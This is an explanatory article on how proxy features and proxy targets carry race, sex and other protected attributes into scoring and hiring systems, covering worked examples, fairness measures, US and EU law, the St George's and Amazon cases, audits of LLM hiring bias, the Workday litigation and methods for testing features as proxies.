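# Finding and Correcting Biased Proxies in Decision-Support Systems

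## What a biased proxy is and why deleting race or sex does not remove it

A decision-support system is software that scores, ranks or flags people to inform decisions about them. Banks use such systems to choose borrowers, employers to sort applications, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and welfare offices to select claims for investigation. The software may decide alone or leave the final decision to an official. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) points out that many of the discrimination risks are similar in both cases, because people tend to follow a computer's advice.

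A bank that wants to predict which loan applicants will repay can train a model on records of past borrowers. Each record contains features, which are the model's input variables, such as income, existing debts, years in the current job and postcode. It also contains the target (or label), the outcome the model must predict, which here is whether the borrower repaid. A training algorithm searches for the combination of features that best fits the past outcomes, and the resulting model gives each new applicant a score, such as an 80% chance of repayment. A loan officer or a fixed cut-off then turns the score into a yes or a no.

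Race, sex, age and disability are protected attributes, characteristics on which the law forbids discrimination. A bank that wants to treat applicants alike might start by deleting those columns from its data before training a model. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness. It often helps, but it seldom removes the whole problem, and it does nothing against some kinds of bias, because "proxy" refers to three different things.

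### Three forms of proxy

A proxy feature reveals membership of a protected group, alone or together with other features. Postcode is the standard example, since address is a good predictor of ethnicity in a segregated city. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, gives the example of a lending model that does not use race but rejects applicants for having attended a particular high school.

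Almost any rich dataset could reveal which group a person belongs to, so *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) separates proxy capacity from proxy use, a distinction it takes from Tschantz's *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022). Capacity is how well a feature allows someone to reconstruct the protected attribute, and use is how far the feature drives the model's predictions. For example, face photographs can reveal skin colour, but a given face-recognition program may not use it to anyone's disadvantage.

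Some legal scholars add a further condition, that the feature predicts the outcome *because* it reveals the group. Weerts and colleagues attribute this narrower definition to the lawyers Prince and Schwarcz. Suppose women drive more safely than men and an insurer has no direct measure of careful driving. Part-time work may then predict fewer claims simply because more women work part-time, so the insurer's model discriminates by proxy under this definition. A hiring model that scores the vocabulary of application letters does not, even if it disadvantages religious believers. Vocabulary may be predictive because it reflects education, and education may go with weaker religious belief. The difference may not matter to a rejected believer, but it should matter to a developer, because a good measure of careful driving would make part-time work useless to the insurer, while no information about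 religion would make vocabulary useless to the employer.

A proxy target is a recorded outcome that stands in for what the decision is really about. An employer wants "good" employees, but no database records that directly, so the developer picks something measurable. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines a company that picks punctuality. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, they will arrive late more often, and the model will give them lower scores even when they do the job better than their colleagues. Using health costs as a substitute for illness has the same problem. Deleting race from the inputs does not remove this bias, because it is in the outcome the model is trained to predict. This is usually called label bias, meaning systematic error in the target that falls more heavily on one group.

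Sometimes the proxy is the group label itself, used in place of a trait that nobody has measured. The developer deliberately includes race or sex because it correlates with that trait. Equations for kidney function, for example, used race to stand for physiology. Deleting the label removes this kind of proxy but may not improve the decision. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, notes that the right medication sometimes depends on race, where race correlates with underlying causes, and that forcing treatment to be unrelated to race could then harm patients. Where possible, it is better to measure the trait itself.

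### How the remaining features carry the deleted attribute

Deleting race or sex from the data does not remove that information if the remaining features, taken together, act as a proxy for it. Researchers call this redundant encoding. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), an early paper in the field, listed it in a "catalog of evils" and classed redlining, the refusal of financial services to whole neighbourhoods, as a well-known form of it.

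Much of the disparity between groups can remain after the group column is deleted, as an invented example shows. A bank has approved 60% of past applicants from group A and 30% from group B. The groups are the same size, and the city has two postcodes, North and South. 90% of group A live in North, and 90% of group B live in South. The bank deletes the group column and trains a model to predict past approval from postcode alone.

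North's applicants are 90% A and 10% B, so its past approval rate is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 30% = 57%. South's is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 30% = 33%. If the model approves applicants in each postcode at that postcode's past rate, it approves 0.9 × 57% + 0.1 × 33% = 54.6% of A and 0.1 × 57% + 0.9 × 33% = 35.4% of B. The selection rate gap, meaning the difference between the groups' approval rates, falls from 30 to 19.2 percentage points, so 64% of it remains even though group membership is not an input to the model.

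The 64% depends on how often postcode matches group. If they match for a share *m* of people, the fraction of the gap that remains is (2*m* − 1)². When *m* is 50%, postcode carries no information about group and the gap disappears. At 70%, 16% of the gap remains, and at 99%, about 96% remains.

A weak proxy is nearly harmless on its own, but several together can reveal group membership. Suppose the bank holds nine features that each match group for 70% of people, and that their mismatches are independent of one another. The majority of the nine matches group for about 90% of people, so a model that relied on it would preserve as much of the gap as the postcode did. *Classification* makes the same point with browsing histories. A visit to Pinterest was only slightly more likely to come from a woman, so it couldn't identify anyone's gender by itself, but a long list of such visits identifies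 it fairly well. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training keeps whatever improves the fit, and if group membership improves the fit, the model can use a reconstruction of it instead.

A cut-off can widen the gap between groups. If the bank approves every applicant whose predicted chance of approval is at least 50%, it accepts everyone in North and no one in South. It therefore approves 90% of A and 10% of B, a gap of 80 percentage points, compared with 30 in the records.

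Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measured how much real datasets reveal about a protected attribute. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, they trained models to predict the attribute from all the other features and scored them by AUC, which here is the chance that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.93 for sex in Adult, a widely used set of US income data, and 0.98 for race in a dataset on violent crime rates, but only 0.69 for race in the COMPAS data on criminal defendants. Some of the proxies in Adult are obvious. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) identifies the entry "Husband" in the relationship column as a proxy for male and "Wife" as one for female.

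Ceccon and colleagues also found that proxy features make label bias more damaging. In the training data, they changed a fifth of the disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones, then tested the models on unaltered data. In Adult, the gap between men and women in the share of high earners the model correctly identified grew from 8 to 21 percentage points. In COMPAS, where race is harder to reconstruct, the racial gap did not grow significantly even when they changed all of the disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes. This is probably because a model has to tell the groups apart to apply one group's false labels to that group alone. If it can't, some of the error spreads to everyone, which narrows the gap without making the predictions any better.

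Deleting the protected attribute can still narrow gaps in selection rates. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, compared models with and without the attribute on two sets of US census data and one of Swiss unemployment records. The models without it had selection rate gaps roughly 15% to 80% smaller, and the loss of accuracy was always below 1%. *Classification*, by contrast, argues that in large sets of features, removing the attribute yields an essentially equivalent model.

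Part of the explanation lies in logistic regression, a very common method that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability along an S-shaped curve. A weight on sex shifts every woman's total by the same amount, but this changes the probability most near 50%, where the curve is steepest and a cut-off usually lies. A shift that moves a prediction from 90% to 95% would move one from 50% to 68%. When Höltgen and Oliver predicted incomes in New York from education and sex, the model classed men as high earners if they had at least an associate's degree, but women only if they had at least a master's. Dropping sex removed the double standard and lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 69.9%.

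Deletion is therefore easy and worth trying. In the census data, though, it narrowed the gap for race by only around 20%, mostly less than for sex.

### Measures of fairness

The selection rate gap doesn't measure whether the right people were selected. Other measures do, and another hypothetical bank shows how they differ. Its model scores each applicant either 80% or 20%, and the bank lends to everyone who scores 80%. Each group has 100 applicants.

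| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants scoring 80% (of whom would repay) | 50 (40) | 20 (16) |
| Applicants scoring 20% (of whom would repay) | 50 (10) | 80 (16) |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 40 of 50 = 80% | 16 of 32 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 68 = 6% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The gap in selection rates is 30 percentage points. Some analysts prefer the ratio of the two rates, here 20/50, or 40%, and treat anything under 80% as a warning sign. Höltgen and Oliver repeat the caution that this test is crude.

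The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the model flags. In this example, it is the share of creditworthy applicants who get a loan, which is 80% in group A and 50% in group B. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that the model flags, here the share of applicants who would fail to repay a loan but get one. The meaning of "positive" depends on the system, which often causes confusion. A false positive in lending benefits the applicant, while one in welfare fraud detection puts an innocent person under investigation.

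Calibration means that people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group. The invented model is perfectly calibrated. Of the applicants who score 80%, 80% would repay in both groups (40 of 50 in A and 16 of 20 in B), and the low scores are equally accurate. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen repayer scores higher than a randomly chosen defaulter, with ties counting half. It measures how well the model ranks people, regardless of the bank's cut-off.

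The same model is therefore fair by calibration and unfair by true positive rate. Fewer members of B would repay (32 against 50), and when such underlying rates differ, a calibrated model cannot also have equal error rates unless it predicts perfectly. Zuiderveen Borgesius attributes much of the public dispute over COMPAS, which estimates whether defendants will reoffend, to this conflict. The journalists who criticised COMPAS compared error rates, while it could meet the calibration standard.

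For proxy targets, a more important weakness is that true positive rates, false positive rates, calibration and AUC are all calculated as if the recorded outcome were correct. If the bank's records wrongly list some members of B as defaulters, a model can match those records, score well on all four measures and still be biased.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The law has its own tests for discrimination. In US law, disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected attribute or on something used in its place. Disparate impact means a neutral-looking rule burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification. The rough European equivalents are direct and indirect discrimination.

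Deleting protected attributes is appealing partly because it seems to avoid disparate treatment. Weerts and colleagues explain that most US scholars have assumed a developer avoids disparate treatment by leaving out those attributes and not picking other variables in order to harm a group. Direct discrimination in European law covers more because it does not require intent. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a decision based on pregnancy is a decision based on sex, and Weerts and colleagues argue that a model could discriminate directly through a feature linked just as tightly to a protected attribute. Most proxy features are linked more loosely, so the main way to challenge them is through disparate impact.

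Disparate-impact claims have become harder to bring in the United States. The Supreme Court has accepted them under the statutes on employment, age discrimination at work and housing, but it has never ruled on credit. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, removed disparate impact from its credit rules, arguing in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that the statute contains no language about effects. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing such claims, as Berry reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). Under the new credit rule, the bank with two postcodes would be liable for its model only if it had chosen postcode to sort by race. Two civil-rights and community-development groups sued over the change on 29 October, as Rouzer announced in *Trump Administration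 Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

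## Group membership read from names and text: admissions and hiring

Medical schools and large employers receive far more applications than their staff can read closely, so software is an obvious choice for the first screening. The most convenient target for training it is the record of past decisions by human selectors. A program that reproduces those decisions saves labour without appearing to change policy. But if the selectors marked some groups down, any trace of group membership in an application, such as a surname, a hobby or the name of a college, will help the program reproduce their decisions.

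### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1980s St George's, in London, had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places. It interviewed about a quarter of the applicants and offered places to roughly 70% of those. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to choose whom to interview. According to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial by Lowry and Macpherson in the *British Medical Journal*, the program was meant to reduce the workload, and the school also hoped it would remove inconsistencies between selectors.

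Franglen analysed how the selectors made their choices, then wrote the program to imitate them. He kept modifying it until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it did all the initial selection. The national application form did not ask about race, so the program used a substitute deduced from each applicant's surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from racial minorities had a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record.

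Franglen tuned his rules by hand to match the panel's gradings, and measured success by how closely they did. A modern training algorithm does much the same thing. The high correlation must have looked like evidence of quality, but it partly measured how closely the program reproduced the panel's prejudice. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program introduced no new bias, but it probably made the old bias harder to escape, since an applicant could no longer hope to be assessed by a fairer selector.

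In December 1986 two senior lecturers at the school, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced Britain's law on race discrimination. In 1988 the commission published its finding that the school had discriminated by both race and sex. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their race or sex. That is 3% of applicants, and equal to about one in eight of the roughly 500 people the school interviewed each year.

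The bias was not apparent from the school's intake. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. Such figures are hard to interpret without the share of non-European names among applicants, which nobody collected. The commission therefore recommended adding a question on racial origin to the national form, an early argument for recording ethnicity to check for bias. It also recommended that everyone involved in selection find out what a program contains, because many staff at St George's did not know and those who did had failed to report the bias. Its other recommendations were that selectors be trained on discrimination and that no one person have sole charge of any stage.

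St George's cooperated with the inquiry, and the commission chose not to serve it with a formal non-discrimination notice. The school stopped using the program and tried to contact people whom it might have harmed. It offered places to only three applicants it had turned down, though the program may have harmed 60 a year.

### Surnames and anonymous forms

If selectors discriminate by surname, hiding the surname should help. The case for trying this came largely from *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* (McManus, Richards and colleagues, 1995), a study of 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990. Applicants from ethnic minorities, about 26% of the total, were accepted less often, partly because they had weaker qualifications and applied later. After the researchers adjusted for education and some other predictors, they were still 1.46 times less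 likely to be accepted (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.74). The disadvantage was statistically significant at 12 of the 28 schools.

Having a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did. The two usually go together, but a Black applicant may be called Williams. If minority applicants lose out because of their schooling or circumstances, Williams should lose out too. But Williams should do better than an equally qualified applicant called Patel if selectors go by the name on the form. The data fit the second explanation better. In Times Higher Education's *Skewed selection needs rethink*, the researchers argued that surnames are arbitrary labels, so their predictive power implies discrimination. A surname may also reflect how recently a family immigrated, but it is hard to see why that should matter so much among applicants with equivalent grades.

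McManus and colleagues also found a likely mechanism. Most people applied before taking their final school exams, so selectors relied on grades estimated by referees, and the selectors gave those estimates less weight for minority applicants. The researchers recommended using anonymous forms without estimated grades and selecting applicants after the exam results were known.

*Difficulties with anonymous shortlisting of medical school applications* (Lumb and Vail, 2000) describes a trial of anonymous forms at Leeds medical school, using 2,047 applications for entry in 1998. A clerk deleted the applicant's name, email address, signature and country of birth wherever they appeared, which was slow because a name could occur up to 15 times on one form. Two admissions tutors then marked each application out of 20, one reading the original and the other the anonymous copy. The tutors also noted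 whether they could tell from an anonymous copy that the applicant belonged to an ethnic minority.

The tutors recognised 164 of the 562 applicants with non-European names (29%), and one tutor recognised nearly half. The clues came mostly from personal statements that mentioned cultural activities and beliefs, and from exam passes in Asian languages. This is redundant encoding in a paper application. The clerk could have deleted those passages too, but non-academic activities earned up to 6 of the 20 marks, so deleting them would have denied minority applicants credit for things they had done. UCAS, the body that handles British university applications, later cited the trial in its own review of name-blind admissions.

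Applicants with non-European names scored 1.5 to 2 points lower out of 40, enough to change the outcome for many of them, because scores clustered just below the threshold for an interview or offer. Yet they scored no better on the anonymous copies, even when the tutors failed to recognise them. Lumb and Vail concluded that direct discrimination by the tutors did not explain the gap, but acknowledged that the tutors knew about the study and may have taken more care to be fair. A trial at one school under those conditions can't overturn a national study from eight years earlier, but it does show that hiding names may not reduce a gap, as would happen if the gap came from what earns points on the form.

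### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon ran into the same problem with a much larger set of clues. The main account, Jeffrey Dastin's Reuters article *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), relies on five people familiar with the project. According to them, a team began building software in 2014 to find the best candidates from their CVs and rate them from one to five stars. The team created 500 models for particular jobs and locations, each trained to recognise about 50,000 terms from past applicants' CVs. Those CVs spanned ten years, and most came from men.

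By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The models marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to programming skills, which nearly all applicants had, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". A reviewer might think to check for the word "women's", but few would recognise these verbs as a proxy for sex.

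Amazon's engineers edited the models to make them neutral to the terms they had found. Dastin's sources said the models might still find other discriminatory ways to sort candidates, which was a reasonable worry with 50,000 terms available. The models also often recommended unqualified people, with nearly random results. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017 because executives had lost hope in the project.

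Amazon confirmed much less than this. It declined to comment on the technical problems and said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that they had looked. The company published no technical account and no figures on how far the ratings of men and women differed. The case is good evidence of how a model can pick up applicants' sex from text, but it gives little evidence of whether the tool harmed any women, or how many.

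### Why language models are harder to inspect

An employer can now paste a CV into a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and ask whether to interview the applicant. This removes one source of bias, because the employer doesn't have to train a model on its own past decisions. But the LLM was trained on an enormous amount of general text, and has learned whatever that text associates with different groups of people.

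Franglen's program used a limited set of items from a form, and anyone who asked could have found "race" among them. Amazon's engineers at least had a list of terms to search. An LLM has no comparable list, because it turns the whole document into numbers and combines them through billions of learned weights, none of which is simply the weight on the word "women's". Statistical tests on a named feature can't be run because the input has no separate column for that feature.

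The models can recognise groups. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked four LLMs to identify the race or ethnicity behind 504 CVs to which the researchers had added names, affiliations and, for some groups, languages. The models gave the intended answer at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants, but only 8% of the time for White applicants, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. However, the researchers had made the clues fairly plain, and the test measured proxy capacity, not proxy use.

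People can also reveal their group membership less deliberately, in ways that removing their names would not hide. Keita and colleagues cite two earlier studies that show this. In Hofmann and colleagues (2024), LLMs suggested less prestigious jobs to people who wrote in African American English. In Glazko and colleagues (2024), GPT-4 ranked a CV lower when disability-related awards were added to it.

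### The name-swap test

Nobody can determine the system's reasons from its weights, so auditors give it two copies of the same CV with different names and check whether the output changes. Economists developed this test for human employers. In Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), fictitious CVs with distinctively White names drew 50% more callbacks in Boston and Chicago than those with distinctively Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points when they compared applications to the same employers and occupations.

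Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the test on 14 LLMs released between May 2023 and April 2026. They created four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, giving 24,024 pairs. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or distinctively White. Each model played a hiring manager and answered yes or no to offering a phone interview. The researchers set the models to always give their most likely answer, which keeps random variation out of the comparison.

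Most pairs get the same answer twice and reveal nothing about the effect of the name. The evidence comes from pairs that split. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, 953 pairs split in favour of the White name and 443 in favour of the Black name. The gap in interview rates is the difference divided by all pairs:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

If race made no difference, each of the 1,396 split pairs would be equally likely to go either way. About 698 would go each way, and a count more than about 40 away from that would be unusual. The actual count was 255 away.

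None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 percentage points, although two of those results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear difference. The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points. Earlier results were often the opposite. In a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan, three models for matching CVs to jobs favoured women's names in only 11.1% of cases.

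Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make their models behave well first reversed the bias and later brought it close to zero. The results for successive OpenAI models fit this explanation, going from 2.1 points in favour of White names to 0.6 in favour of Black names and then to no clear gap. But the audit included only one model from 2023 and did not test the explanation.

A model can have no average racial gap and still turn some people down because of their names, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, favoured Black names by 3 points on average, but its answer changed with the name in 3,643 pairs (15%), and many of those changes favoured the White name. Even the most consistent of the later models changed its answer in 547 pairs.

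### When audits disagree

The audit by Keita and colleagues, published a few months later, reached a different conclusion about sex. They took 2,484 anonymous CVs and made 12 versions of each, for men and women of six racial or ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills but differed in name and title, pronouns, affiliations and a few descriptive phrases. For example, a woman might be described as "empathetic" and a "people manager", and a man as "decisive" and a "technical lead". Five LLMs, acting either as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior HR expert, estimated a salary for each applicant, suggested jobs and wrote a short recommendation.

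Every model gave the male version a higher average salary estimate in both roles, by 1% to 2.8%. When GPT-4o-mini acted as an ordinary recruiter, its average estimate was $899 higher for the male version. Differences by race were less consistent across models.

Some of this gap may not be bias in the ordinary sense, because an employer could have a reason to pay a technical lead more than a people manager. Keita and colleagues therefore ran a further test on 300 CVs, varying the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. Male-sounding descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. A man's name, title and pronouns raised it in four of the eight, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. The effect of the descriptions deserves attention too, since it resembles Amazon's trouble with "executed" and "captured" and a test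 that swapped only names would have missed it.

Gao and colleagues found that most recent models favored women for an interview, while Keita and colleagues found that all their models predicted lower pay for women. These results do not contradict each other, because the audits used different clues, different questions and mostly different models. But one kind of test is not enough to call a model fair or biased against women. Neither audit covered the strongest models of late 2026.

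In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau and colleagues found that the size and even the direction of LLMs' apparent bias depended on which clue they used to signal race or sex. They tested first names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels, and the clues for a given group changed the models' responses in ways that only partly overlapped. The experiment used 14.8 million prompts, according to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), an audit of medical advice that reviews this work. Results differ partly because a name never signals race alone, but also hints at class, education and citizenship.

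How an LLM is asked to assess applicants can matter as much as their names. Vohra and Ravikiran, in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), tested LLMs on hiring, lending and medical triage with applications that differed only by name. They registered 36 comparisons in advance, which prevents researchers from picking out striking results afterwards, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Their yes-or-no hiring test could detect differences of roughly half a percentage point, so too little data alone does not explain the null result there. Switching from rating applicants one at a time to ranking them against each other produced effects as large as the demographic ones.

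Comparing two names can also miss an effect that both names share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared CVs with names against the same CVs without names. Adding either a man's or a woman's name lowered one Gemini model's score for an underqualified applicant and raised one Claude model's score for a well-qualified applicant. Swapping the man's name for the woman's could show no gap in either case.

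A laboratory test may also be too simple to resemble an employer's actual system. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks first asked models for yes-or-no hiring decisions and told them not to discriminate. The measured bias fell almost to zero. They then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. With the same instructions against bias, interview rates for different groups differed by up to 15%, and Keita and colleagues note that the bias favoured Black and female candidates. An employer who relies on a vendor's simple test, or on a line in the prompt about fairness, could easily miss this bias.

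A name-swap test also cannot detect a proxy elsewhere in the CV, however well the names are chosen, because it holds everything but the name constant. A model that marks down every applicant with a two-year gap in employment will treat Emily and Lakisha, or Emily and Greg, alike in the test. But it will still reject more women than men if women more often take time out to raise children. Detecting this disparity requires the results for real applicants, broken down by group.

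### The Workday litigation

The best-known attempt to prove such discrimination in court is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations, some of which use its AI features to help sort applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its AI hiring tools and was rejected every time. Some of the rejections in the case allegedly came within hours, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*.

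The plaintiffs' theory combines several of the mechanisms above. They argue that Mobley's CV could have revealed his race because it lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college. They also claim that Workday trains its tools on information about employers' existing workforces. That would repeat St George's mistake, with data on current employees taking the place of the panel's gradings. Another plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that the tools can infer disability from employment gaps or a history of medical leave. Workday denies wrongdoing, disputes the claim about training, and says its tools assess qualifications.

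In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the claims that Workday intended to discriminate but let disparate-impact claims go forward, on the theory that the company acts as the employers' agent. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, had supported Mobley at that stage. The agency later deleted the guidance it had relied on, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered it to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims.

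In May 2025, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California preliminarily approved a collective action (a group lawsuit that people must choose to join) over alleged age discrimination. Workday had objected that its tools might affect applicants differently at different employers. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), the court held that Mobley had adequately alleged a single policy, the use of Workday's recommendation system, and a shared injury, the loss of a chance to compete on equal terms. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

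In June 2026, the court also allowed claims under California law, even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools there. The lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* note that this was not a decision on the merits. The court also did not examine whether an algorithm can infer illness from gaps in a CV, because Workday's only argument against the disability theory was that the plaintiffs had added it too late. The court dismissed a separate claim about Asian American applicants because it went beyond the changes the plaintiffs were permitted to make.

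No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. The rulings so far have decided which claims may proceed and who may join them. On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November, Workday opposed that request and asked the court to break up the age collective.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments from the filings. Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions, and that each employer chooses whether to turn on the three features at issue. It also says that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people in the age collective, there is no evidence that any of those features scored or ranked them. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a feature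 as from nearly 500 that had not.

That last comparison is weak evidence for either side. By the plaintiffs' figures, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, or one for every 13 applications. Most applicants to any employer will be rejected or hear nothing, with or without AI. It is more useful to compare how often older and younger applicants, or Black and White applicants, got through where a feature was on. The case may lack the evidence to do this for age. Workday says that the data it handed over contain no ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

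## Testing whether an input variable stands in for a protected group

A developer who suspects that a feature stands in for race or sex can measure its proxy capacity, meaning how well it reveals group membership. More demanding tests also check whether the model uses that information. Both kinds of test require data on each person's group, which lenders often have to estimate.

### Association between one feature and the group

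The quickest test measures how strongly a feature is related to the group column and gives the result as a single number. For numerical features this is usually correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Mutual information, which also works for categories, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The version Weerts and colleagues used runs from 0 (the variables are independent) to 1 (they are interchangeable).

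In a test on Adult, a US income dataset, the relationship column was the strongest candidate for a proxy for sex, scoring 0.271 on a scale that goes up to 1. Native country was the strongest candidate for race, at 0.094. Despite its low score, the relationship column reveals the sex of almost everyone listed as a husband or wife. All but one of the 19,716 husbands are male, and all but three of the 2,331 wives are female. The score is low because it averages over everybody, and other entries in the column reveal much less. "Not in family", for example, covers 6,713 men and 5,870 women.

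A feature can identify members of one group but not the other. In a country that bars same-sex couples from marrying, nearly every gay or lesbian applicant will be listed as "never married", but so will many straight applicants. The overall association between marital status and sexual orientation is then only moderate, yet a bank that favors married applicants denies that advantage to nearly all gay and lesbian applicants.

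It therefore helps to look at the counts behind the score, although these can also mislead when a category is small. All 23 people from Laos in the Adult dataset are listed as Asian or Pacific Islander, but 23 people are too few to prove much. A developer who checks hundreds of values against several groups will also find some apparent proxies by chance.

Testing features one at a time cannot find a proxy made of several features. Weerts and colleagues imagine a boys' school that began to admit girls in a certain year. Once it has plenty of female graduates, the school's name is weak evidence of an applicant's sex, and so is the applicant's age. But together they identify some applicants as men, because everyone who went there and is above a certain age is a man.

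### Predicting the group from all the features

A developer can catch such combinations by training a classifier to predict the group from all the other features. Ceccon and colleagues did this for sex in the Adult dataset and got an AUC of 0.93. The AUC should be measured on people who were not in the training data. Weerts and colleagues trace the approach to a test for disparate impact by Feldman and colleagues (2015).

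In the example of the bank with nine weak features, each feature matched group membership for 70% of people, which gives an AUC of 0.70 when the bank tests it alone. A classifier that counts how many of the nine point to group A reaches 0.96. If the bank had only tested its features one by one, it might have approved all nine.

The classifier must be able to detect any pattern the deployed model could. A purely linear classifier might miss the boys' school because the clue is the combination of school and age, while a decision tree can split the data by school and then age. Weerts and colleagues suggest testing with the same type of model that makes the real decisions.

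The bank can't tell from a high AUC which features to worry about. It could remove them one at a time and see how far the AUC falls, but when features overlap, removing any one of them has little effect. Dropping one of the nine lowers the AUC only from 0.96 to 0.95. A high AUC also doesn't show that the model uses the information about group membership. And because AUC is an average over all pairs of people, it can stay low when a feature gives no information about most people but identifies the group of a few almost with certainty.

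### Finding the most revealing part of a feature

*Now You See Me Now You Don't*, a November 2026 paper, proposes a test for that last problem. Its author, Nirek Sharma, works for Upstart, an AI-based lending marketplace. Upstart paid for the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods, so it has a commercial interest in them.

Sharma's test finds the value or range of a feature where members of the group are most concentrated. For a categorical feature, it calculates the group's share of the people with each value. For a numerical feature, it first divides the range into regions, such as ten with equal numbers of people, and calculates the group's share in each. It flags the feature if the highest share reaches a threshold, *T*. The developer learns which value or range caused the flag and which group it reveals.

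The threshold depends on how common the group is. Let π be the group's share of the population and *B* the strength of evidence that the developer requires. *B* is a ratio: how many times more common the region is among members of the group than among everyone else. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone in the region belongs to the group are *B* times the odds for the population as a whole. Turning those odds back into a share gives

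*T* = *B*π / (1 − π + *B*π)

If the group makes up 20% of the population and the developer sets *B* at 19, *T* is 3.8 / (0.8 + 3.8), or 0.826. The test flags the feature if at least 82.6% of the people in some region belong to the group.

Flagging any region where the group's share reaches 95% would be simpler, but it would require far stronger evidence for a rare group than for a common one.

| Group's share of the population | *B* needed to reach a fixed 95% cut-off | Cut-off when *B* is fixed at 19 |
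|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.75 | 98.7% |
| 50% | 19 | 95% |
| 20% | 76 | 82.6% |
| 3% | 614 | 37% |

If a group makes up 3% of the population, a value would have to be 614 times more common inside the group than outside it for the fixed rule to flag it. Almost no feature is that revealing, so the rule would protect almost no one but the majority.

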